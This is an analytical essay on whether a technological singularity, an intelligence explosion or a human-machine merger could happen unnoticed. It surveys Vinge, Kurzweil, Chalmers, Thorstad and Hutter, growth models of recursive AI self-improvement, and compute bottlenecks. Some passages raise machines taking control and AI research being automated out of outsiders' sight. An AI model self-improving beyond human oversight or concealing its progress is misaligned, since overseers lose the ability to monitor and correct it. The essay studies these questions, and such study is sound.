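# Could a Technological Singularity or a Human-Machine Merger Happen Unnoticed?

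## What is meant by a singularity, a merger and "unnoticed"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer predict or follow technological change, because an intelligence greater than theirs drives it. Most accounts involve superintelligence, an intelligence that exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Some writers expect machines to reach that level on their own, while others expect a merger, in which humans and machines form one system that ought to count as a single mind, agent or organism. The idea of a singularity dates from the 1950s, and for most of the time since, people have argued about whether and when it would happen. Some now claim that a singularity or a merger has already begun without most people noticing. In 2026, several heads of technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, declared that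 the singularity had arrived.

Whether a singularity or a human-machine merger could go unnoticed depends a good deal on what the terms mean. "Singularity" can refer to a runaway process that starts one night in a laboratory or to a slow change over decades in how people think, and people would fail to notice these in quite different ways.

### The main formulations

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam gave no date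 for the conversation and did not present the words as von Neumann's own, though later writers have often done so. It is probably unwise to rely on the exact wording, because Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter announcing the first draft, that he wrote it "in haste" to meet a deadline. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no limit, not even infinity. Both mathematicians would have known that, so if the phrase was deliberate, it suggests a breakdown of prediction more than a quantity shooting upwards.

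In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added thinking machines, which Ulam's sentence does not mention. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its central passage, which Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This loop, in which an AI system improves the AI that does the next round of improvement, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people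 ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 text by Good and cites Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

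Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, presented the best-known version of the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He thought von Neumann had still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence was the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

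He saw four routes to it:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that one may reasonably count the user as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The waking network and the intimate interface matter most to what could go unnoticed, because neither requires anyone to set out to build a thinking machine. Vinge classed both as intelligence amplification, which he thought was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He also thought it was well under way, in most cases "not even recognized by its developers for what it is". He counted every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on as some increase over natural intelligence. He proposed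 treating a well-organised team on a local network as a "combination organism", and he suspected that the worldwide Internet might bring on the singularity first.

This part of Vinge's account can set the bar for superhuman intelligence too low. He remarked that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If that is enough for superhuman intelligence, the merger had happened by 1993, and the claim is true but hardly worth making. This is why the stricter meaning of merger given at the start requires the human and the machine to form something that deserves to count as one mind, agent or organism. Heavy use of machines does not qualify, and a person at a keyboard may fall well short of a merger however good the answers are.

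Vinge also described the symptoms people should see as a singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he expected other artists to run into it too. The singularity would also become an ordinary topic of conversation.

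Even with these warnings, Vinge thought the precipitating event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined one of them protesting that the earlier models had all been catatonic and the team had only been tweaking some parameters. He did not imagine that the surprise could last. A month or two later, or a day or two, the world would be in what he called the Post-Human era. On the AI route, Vinge therefore supports only the claim that the trigger could go unnoticed, not that the singularity itself could.

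Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and long-time forecaster of AI, made the merger central to his account of the Singularity. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by holding a text conversation that nobody could tell from a human's. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the same forecast covered artificial general intelligence, a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It would complete the merger of biological thinking with technology, leaving no distinction between human and machine. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept to his schedule, which he bases on long-run charts of computing power per dollar. He predicted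 human-level AI by 2029, a connection between the upper layers of the brain's cortex and the cloud during the 2030s, and minds extended many millions of times over by 2045.

In both books, Kurzweil says he does not mean a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, which is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. He wrote in 2005 that growth rates stay finite but become so extreme that they would look like a rupture in history to "unenhanced biological humanity". He expects people who merge with the machines to improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt. The same change that looks like a rupture to people who only watch it may therefore feel like a series of manageable upgrades to those who take part.

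### Three schools and what each would lead one to see

The word "singularity" had come to cover enough different ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of machine intelligence, sorted them into three schools in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict.

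The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, argues that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which can be used to forecast with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. Vinge's event horizon school argues that humans have been the most intelligent minds on Earth for about a hundred thousand years, and that a future shaped by more intelligent minds will be different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would require playing at its level. The intelligence explosion school, associated with Good and Yudkowsky, argues that because intelligence produces technology, technology that improves intelligence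 creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that progress then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

Suppose someone charts AI progress across the years in which machines overtake people. If the strong claim of accelerating change is right, the points stay on the old curve, the forecasts keep coming true, and there is no particular day to look for. If the strong explosion claim is right, the points rise above the curve, because the researchers are now machines that work faster than the people who set the earlier pace. The event horizon claim implies almost nothing about where the points go, but it gives reason to expect that human forecasts will start to fail in ways humans cannot repair. That failure might not be absolute,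 since a spectator who could not guess Deep Blue's next move could still make a decent guess at who would win. Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict between the schools with a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast contradicts the strong versions of both the explosion and event horizon claims.

The three disagree mostly about what happens at the crossing and after it, so smooth exponential growth up to today fits both Kurzweil's view and an explosion theory in which the chain of improvements has not yet gone critical. The critical point would also be hard to spot in the data. If every 100 improvements lead to 98 more, the chain dies out; if they lead to 102, it grows until something physical stops it. After five rounds, the counts would be about 90 and 110, a difference that noisy data could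 easily hide.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* further divides the idea of an intelligence explosion by separating three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires training new models, while the production loop requires building factories. It therefore seems that a software explosion could make some progress inside a company's existing data centres before outsiders could see any sign of it. A full-stack explosion would involve construction sites, which would be hard to keep secret.

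### An event or a period

Critics have reasonably doubted that the singularity is a coherent notion, because its definitions vary so much. They dismissed it as speculative, empirically unsound or pseudo-scientific, but Eden (2016) found in *The Singularity Controversy* that by 2009 it was still unclear what exactly they were attacking. Accounts of the singularity disagreed about its causes, consequences and timescale, and about whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an altered human. They also disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether there had been others before.

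Eden thinks every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of the century includes superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The accounts divide into two scenarios, one in which artificial minds become superintelligent and one in which humans do, by merging with their technology. Eden blames much of the public confusion on people mixing up the two.

This helps the definition more than the timing, which remains vague. Eden allows the discontinuity to last from a few hours to several decades, and people living through a decades-long one could not easily tell it from ordinary history. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank that step above earlier jumps in complexity. Chaisson and a believer in the singularity could agree on every measurement and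 still disagree about whether one had happened.

Even a single author can define the Singularity inconsistently. Kurzweil called it a period in 2005 and an event in 2024. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the fifth being the merger of technology with human intelligence, and in 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would begin with that epoch. In his 2024 book, humanity enters the fifth epoch when a machine passes the Turing test, which he expects in 2029, but the Singularity happens around 2045. If his predictions hold, in 2035 the Singularity will have begun by the 2005 definition but will still be ten years away by the 2024 one. Some disputes about whether people have failed to notice the singularity may only be disputes about which of these starting points to use.

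### Four ways to go unnoticed

"Unnoticed" is at least as ambiguous as "singularity". It can mean that a change is hidden from outsiders, that people see it without recognising what it is, that it is too gradual to register, or that nobody in a given position could observe it even in principle. To examine any of these claims, we need to know who fails to notice and for how long. The recognition lag is the time between an event and its recognition by a given group, and it can differ between groups for the same event.

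An event can go unnoticed in the sense that it is hidden from outsiders, as a surprise party is hidden from the person it is for. The insiders know about it all along and could say when it began. The natural example, from the software version of the explosion school, is an AI company whose systems have started to improve themselves. The company might keep this from the public and from governments for as long as its staff stayed quiet and nothing in its products revealed it. Such a secret is vulnerable because the people keeping it can talk.

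A patient who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion notices the symptoms but misidentifies their cause. People can make the same mistake about a change they are helping to bring about, as in Vinge's examples of the researcher who was just tweaking parameters and the developers of intelligence amplification. The mistake lasts until somebody supplies the correct description and others accept it. This may take an hour for the patient but a generation for a change in a whole society. The dispute over the new description can last much longer, since there is no equivalent of a blood test that both sides would trust.

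People who look continuously and keep no records can miss a gradual change. Parents who see their child every day do not see the child grow, but a grandmother who visits at Christmas sees it at once, and pencil marks on a door frame would have shown it to anybody. In Kurzweil's parable, the owner of a lake watches for months while lily pads, which double every few days, cover less than one per cent of the water. He decides it is safe to take a holiday and returns a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish, because seven doublings multiply the pads 128 times. The parable explains why people miss the early stage of exponential growth, but it also shows that such growth eventually becomes obvious. Anyone who says that a singularity is under way and too gradual to notice should therefore be able to say roughly how much longer it can stay unnoticed.

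People cannot observe the moment they fall asleep, because the faculty that would observe it is shutting down. The moment is unobservable in principle, but only to the sleeper. Someone lying awake beside them can observe it, and the sleeper can work out the time the next morning from the clock and the last page they remember reading. Writers on the singularity more often use an image in which outsiders are the ones who cannot see. Eden compares the discontinuity to the event horizon of a black hole, from which no light escapes, so outside observers cannot see what happens inside, though insiders may know everything. The claim that nobody could ever tell that a singularity had happened, from any position or by any inference, is much stronger. Vinge and Kurzweil do not make it, and both described worlds that would differ visibly from this one.

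The senses can also overlap. A company can keep a result secret when even its own staff have not understood its importance. A leak would then make the result public without making its importance clear.

### Weighing an observation

Signs for and against a singularity are easy to collect, but it matters more how much each sign should change someone's belief. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

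Suppose someone wakes to a wet street and wonders whether it rained in the night. Rain would leave the street wet nine times in ten, and on a night without rain a cleaning lorry wets it one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the forecast put the odds of rain at one to three (25 per cent), the wet street raises them to nine to three (75 per cent). A church bell that strikes seven would have done so whether or not it rained, so its ratio is one and hearing it doesn't change the odds. The same holds for a dry street if a neighbour insists that rain fell but left no trace. A dry street fits his story exactly as well as it fits a night without rain, so it neither supports nor refutes his story.

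Vinge wrote that if machine minds turned out to be unachievable, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. By Kurzweil's figures, it did not level off then. He estimates that a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. How strongly this favours a coming singularity depends almost entirely on how probable continued growth was if no singularity was coming. Suppose the probability of continued growth was 0.9 if a singularity was coming. Someone who shared Vinge's view of chip design might have given it 0.1 otherwise, for a ratio of nine. An engineer who expected ordinary teams to keep making better chips anyway might have given it 0.8, for a ratio barely above one.

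## The argument that AI leads to an intelligence explosion, and the objections

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long, so it is unclear what a critic would have to deny. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated it as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they reject.

### Chalmers's argument

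Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

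Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. On this cautious timetable, his conclusion could come true over most of a lifetime, which might well be too gradual for people to notice.

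He gives two main reasons to expect AI. First, the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The step to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation also stops being extendible at some point, because a more accurate copy of a brain is still the same brain. Computer programs and learning algorithms, however, usually leave room for improvement.

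The step to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If it is also 10 per cent better at designing machines, it can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and if this continues, the 49th machine will be over a hundred times as intelligent as a human. If each gain is instead half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than a human.

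Chalmers defends the thesis mainly with an example. He suggests that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this small difference was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the dawn of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the thesis holds through a long run of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both points seem right, so the thesis needs better evidence than this example.

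Chalmers sorts the obstacles to an explosion into three classes. Structural obstacles prevent intelligence from amplifying itself, for instance because humans are already near the upper limit or because returns diminish. Correlation obstacles arise when a capacity amplifies itself but brings few other interesting capacities with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, and Chalmers thinks the most likely is that people or machines choose not to build successors, or stop others from doing so.

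Correlation obstacles bear most directly on whether an explosion could go unnoticed. Chalmers points out that his argument doesn't depend on a general notion of intelligence, only on some capacity, such as programming ability, that helps whoever has it create systems with more of it. If programming ability exploded but barely carried over to medicine, politics or war, programmers would notice at once, but everyone else might mistake it for a few years of strong growth in the software industry.

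### How growth could run away

An intelligence explosion differs from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without thinking any better. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the work. They need two years for the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so they finish the following two years' worth of work in one calendar year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. The calendar time adds up to

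2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Most of the speed-up comes right at the end. After three and a half years, the machines are 8 times as fast as they were at the start, and with a day and a half to go they are about 1,000 times as fast.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would prevent intelligence from growing to infinity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) agrees that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But he argues that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that merely approaching those limits would transform the world. He also considers whether anyone inside or outside an intelligence explosion would perceive it.

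A more serious weakness of the series is that every doubling takes the same two years of work, however many have gone before. A more general equation drops this assumption. Let I stand for the capability of the AI systems that do the research. Then

dI/dt = a·I^(1+b),

where dI/dt is the speed at which I increases, a sets the initial pace, and b determines whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls as I increases. If b is zero, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, the percentage rises with I, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve reaches infinity after 1/(a·b) years, counting from I = 1. If b is below zero, the percentage falls, so I keeps increasing but each doubling takes longer than the last. The Solomonoff-Yudkowsky series corresponds to b = 1 and a = 1/4, which again gives four years.

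Here are three cases that all start at I = 1 with the same initial growth rate (a = 0.5 per year):

| Time | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| After 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| After 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| After 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After one year, the highest figure is only 14 per cent above the lowest, but after three years it is more than five times the lowest. On these numbers, noisy data could hide an explosion for only a year or two.

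Recent work usually expresses the same idea with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains it with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same hardware. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers then need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half for the second, so progress fizzles out. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling after that also takes 50% more papers than the last, the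 doublings keep getting faster, and in the model an infinite number of them fits into eight months.

The dividing line is at r = 1 because doubling the software also doubles the workforce. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, and growth is exponential. Progress slows if it takes more than twice as much work (r below 1) and accelerates if it takes less (r above 1). If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, b = 1 − 1/r in the growth equation, so the columns of the table correspond to r = 0.67, r = 1 and r = 2.

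### Diminishing returns

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he observes that AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then get stuck. If each generation improves by only half as much as the previous one, a system can keep improving itself forever without more than doubling its original intelligence.

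Thorstad makes a similar argument with evidence from other fields. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in research effort kept Moore's law going. Thorstad thinks the problems themselves get harder, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not change that.

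This is a good reason to expect r to be finite, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Thorstad uses Moore's law to illustrate declining productivity, but it implies an r of roughly 5. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which makes more than 21 doublings, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Forethought cites similar figures, about 5 for graphics chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, and warns that both may be somewhat too high. Chip design did not explode, presumably because people still did most of the research and better chips did not produce more people.

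The evidence on AI software is thinner. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated r by comparing the growth in the efficiency of algorithms with the growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out important gains in capability, so their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stays fixed, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing rapidly and may have depended on that growth. Since that range includes values above and below 1, it is little evidence for or against an explosion.

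A more recent review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), relies on work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI systems took over all AI research, r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

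Thorstad's stronger objection is that growth has to be sustained, and these estimates don't show that it would be. Under the growth equation, for progress to become ten times faster, software must become about 130 times better if r = 1.9 and a million times better if r = 1.2. r would have to stay constant throughout that improvement, but the estimates come from past research by humans. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

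There is also some doubt about whether a copy of an AI system counts as another researcher. The forum post *rebooting the singularity* presents a paper that the post's author wrote with Davidson in reply to sceptics. A commenter objected that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, whereas copies are all the same. The author replied that copies of an imaginary star engineer called Ava could retrain and develop their own ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. If so, r for machine researchers is lower than the figures based on human research.

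The value of r also affects what outsiders would see. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI systems do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and the first doubling of software takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which they think may be similar to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources, including better and more plentiful hardware. A company could therefore hand all its research over to machines, and outsiders who watched only the pace of progress might notice nothing unusual. With r at 3, five doublings take about ten weeks, and the change would be much easier to notice unless the company kept the results to itself.

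### Bottlenecks

Even if r is high, a single slow step can limit how much the whole process speeds up. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes become much faster but the rest cannot. The whole algorithm then becomes at most ten times faster. The same limit applies to research if a tenth of the work still needs a human.

That limit is real, but it still allows a tenfold speed-up, which Chan and colleagues describe as radical acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same computing power do more AI research from improvements that shrink the share of tasks only humans can do. The second kind raises the limit. If that share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up in Thorstad's example would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. No one knows how quickly it will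 fall, because there is no good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

Computing power is the bottleneck that researchers have studied most closely. AI researchers need it to run experiments, and in a software explosion the amount of hardware stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the improvement of algorithms as

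dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F combines research compute K with cognitive labour L. The exponent φ captures how existing progress affects further progress, and λ allows for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute within F. If σ is above 1, a growing population of AI researchers can make up for fixed compute, and an explosion occurs when φ + λ > 1, which is the same condition as r > 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps the total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ > 1, in which case even a constant number of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

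To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline model gave σ = 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. Their second model, based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models, gave σ = −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because, although compute became much cheaper, the largest AI models grew so quickly that the price of each frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

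Both numbers probably deserve little weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct data on research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

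Still, the split shows that the disagreement is about whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute that an experiment of a given size needs. But that reduction doesn't help if the largest models grow just as fast and experiments have to keep up with them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want more data from the companies.

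Other bottlenecks have received less study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and training compute to the list. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and a new generation that needs a full run cannot arrive sooner, however fast its designers think. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. This could work, but there is no direct evidence of how much it would help.

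### The human level, self-improvement and the limits of intelligence

Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than people had believed, and human intelligence is only one part of a spectrum that also includes cockroaches and mice. The usual answer is that no other animal can design new intelligence, but Walsh finds this circular because it assumes that humans are clever enough to start an explosion.

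He is right that nothing magical happens at the human level, but explosion theories don't require it. Chalmers allows that a self-improving system could start far below human intelligence, and Eth and Davidson set their threshold at the point where AI systems can do all of AI research. That point matters because humans do this research now, and their numbers grow slowly. AI systems could reach it without seeming human in conversation or matching people at everything else, so anyone waiting for those signs could miss the start of an explosion.

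Walsh's best-known argument is that faster computers alone will not produce intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This works well against anyone who expects faster chips to turn a mediocre system into a brilliant one, but less well against the Solomonoff-Yudkowsky series, which starts with machines that can already do the research.

He also argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's own ability. Deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, but people, rather than those systems, improved deep learning. The example is now somewhat dated. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system based on a language model, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

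The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts such results but thinks they fall far short of a self-sustaining process. He compares them to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made progress with individual components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one. He also doubts that optimisation leads to new concepts, and asks what mathematical objective a machine could have pursued to arrive at calculus or quantum mechanics. If AI progress depends on such concepts, his objection is strong. But an explosion might go far through ordinary improvements, which make up much of what the estimates of r measure.

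Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Walsh points out that physical laws constrain any thinking machine, and that complex systems often have limits of their own, such as the number of stable relationships a primate can maintain. He sees little reason to think any such limit lies far above the human level. Thorstad adds that growth processes in nature run into physical constraints, and that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide. Chalmers, however, thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum. Eth and Davidson note that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough for science and engineering. So there is probably some room above the human level, but these arguments don't establish how much.

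Walsh's argument from computational complexity seems weaker. He is right that even a very fast computer can't solve an undecidable problem, and that some problems grow harder too quickly for exponential progress to keep up. But humans face the same problems and get by with approximate methods, as AI systems do, so a machine could far surpass humans without solving any of them exactly.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

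Some of this dispute is about words. Thorstad's singularity hypothesis requires sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and control humanity's fate. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. If progress became ten times faster for a year and then levelled off, they could say that an explosion had happened and Thorstad could say that the singularity hypothesis was false, and both would be right. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a weak version of the hypothesis alongside the strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of self-improvement credible.

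The choice of scale causes further confusion. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. Yet Thorstad uses such a scale to argue that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. One of his examples is the Elo rating in chess, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Estimates of r based on efficiency avoid part of this problem because they measure how much less computing power a program needs for the same performance.

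The remaining questions are factual: how large r is when hardware stays fixed, whether small experiments can replace large ones, which tasks will still need humans, and how far away the limits are. Much of the data needed to answer them exists only inside the AI companies, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of research could happen without outsiders seeing it. Their group includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and takes the possibility of an explosion very seriously. But they wrote in September 2026 that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, though newer systems were probably getting close.

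## Whether an explosion could be invisible in principle

Having all of the AI companies' data would settle little if nobody could observe an intelligence explosion. Hutter argued in 2012 that this might be the case. He imagined a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world, which might begin as something like the online world Second Life, populated with scans of human brains. He called these programs insiders. The outsiders are ordinary biological humans who watch without speeding up themselves. He argued that the insiders would feel nothing unusual, while the outsiders would soon be unable to recognise what they were watching. He asked whether an explosion has actually happened if neither group experiences one.

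### What insiders would notice

Suppose the computers running the virtual world become twice as fast, and everything in that world speeds up equally. An insider thinks twice as quickly, but the virtual sun also crosses the sky twice as quickly. Every clock the insider could check has sped up by the same factor, so a day feels as long as it did before. The same is true of any speedup, however large.

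The speed-up would be imperceptible to insiders only if they couldn't see out. Hutter accepts that insiders with a window on the real world would see it slow down. A day and a half before the singularity in the Solomonoff-Yudkowsky series, the machines run about 1,000 times as fast as at the start. An insider listening to a human then would wait well over an hour for a five-second sentence to end. Even without a window, the insiders would probably know about the speed-up without feeling it, because in Hutter's account they supply the blueprints for the faster computers.

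An insider who speeds up along with the rest of the world is also no more intelligent, because they make the same decisions as before. Hutter points out that if only the insider speeds up, they have more time to think between events and should make better decisions, though with less new information. If the extra computing power instead adds more inhabitants, each one stays as intelligent as before. Any explosion would then belong to the society as a whole, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, and Hutter thinks the individuals would not experience it.

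Insiders could still discover the change afterward. A mathematician who rereads her notes from ten years ago and finds them childish notices a change that she never felt happening. Insiders who kept records could do the same, or they could retake last year's exams and see how easy they had become.

### What outsiders would see

For a while, outsiders could record the insiders and play the recordings in slow motion. At 1,000 times human speed, however, a recording of one real day covers 1,000 virtual days and takes nearly three years to watch at a normal pace, so the viewers fall further behind. Eventually their equipment can't keep up, and they can measure only coarse physical properties such as heat. Hutter doubts they would still connect these readings with intelligence. The insiders could slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can take in only so much, and a person who kept up by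 adding more and more artificial parts would in effect become an insider.

Hutter supports this with a result from information theory. Compression works by removing patterns. A file containing a million copies of the same letter, for example, shrinks to one short instruction to repeat that letter. Any pattern left in a compressed file could be used to shrink it further, so a fully compressed file has no patterns left, and anyone without the means to unpack it would be unable to distinguish it from a record of coin tosses. A digital society would have good reasons to compress its data, such as saving memory, so Hutter suggests that it might look more and more like noise as its intelligence increased.

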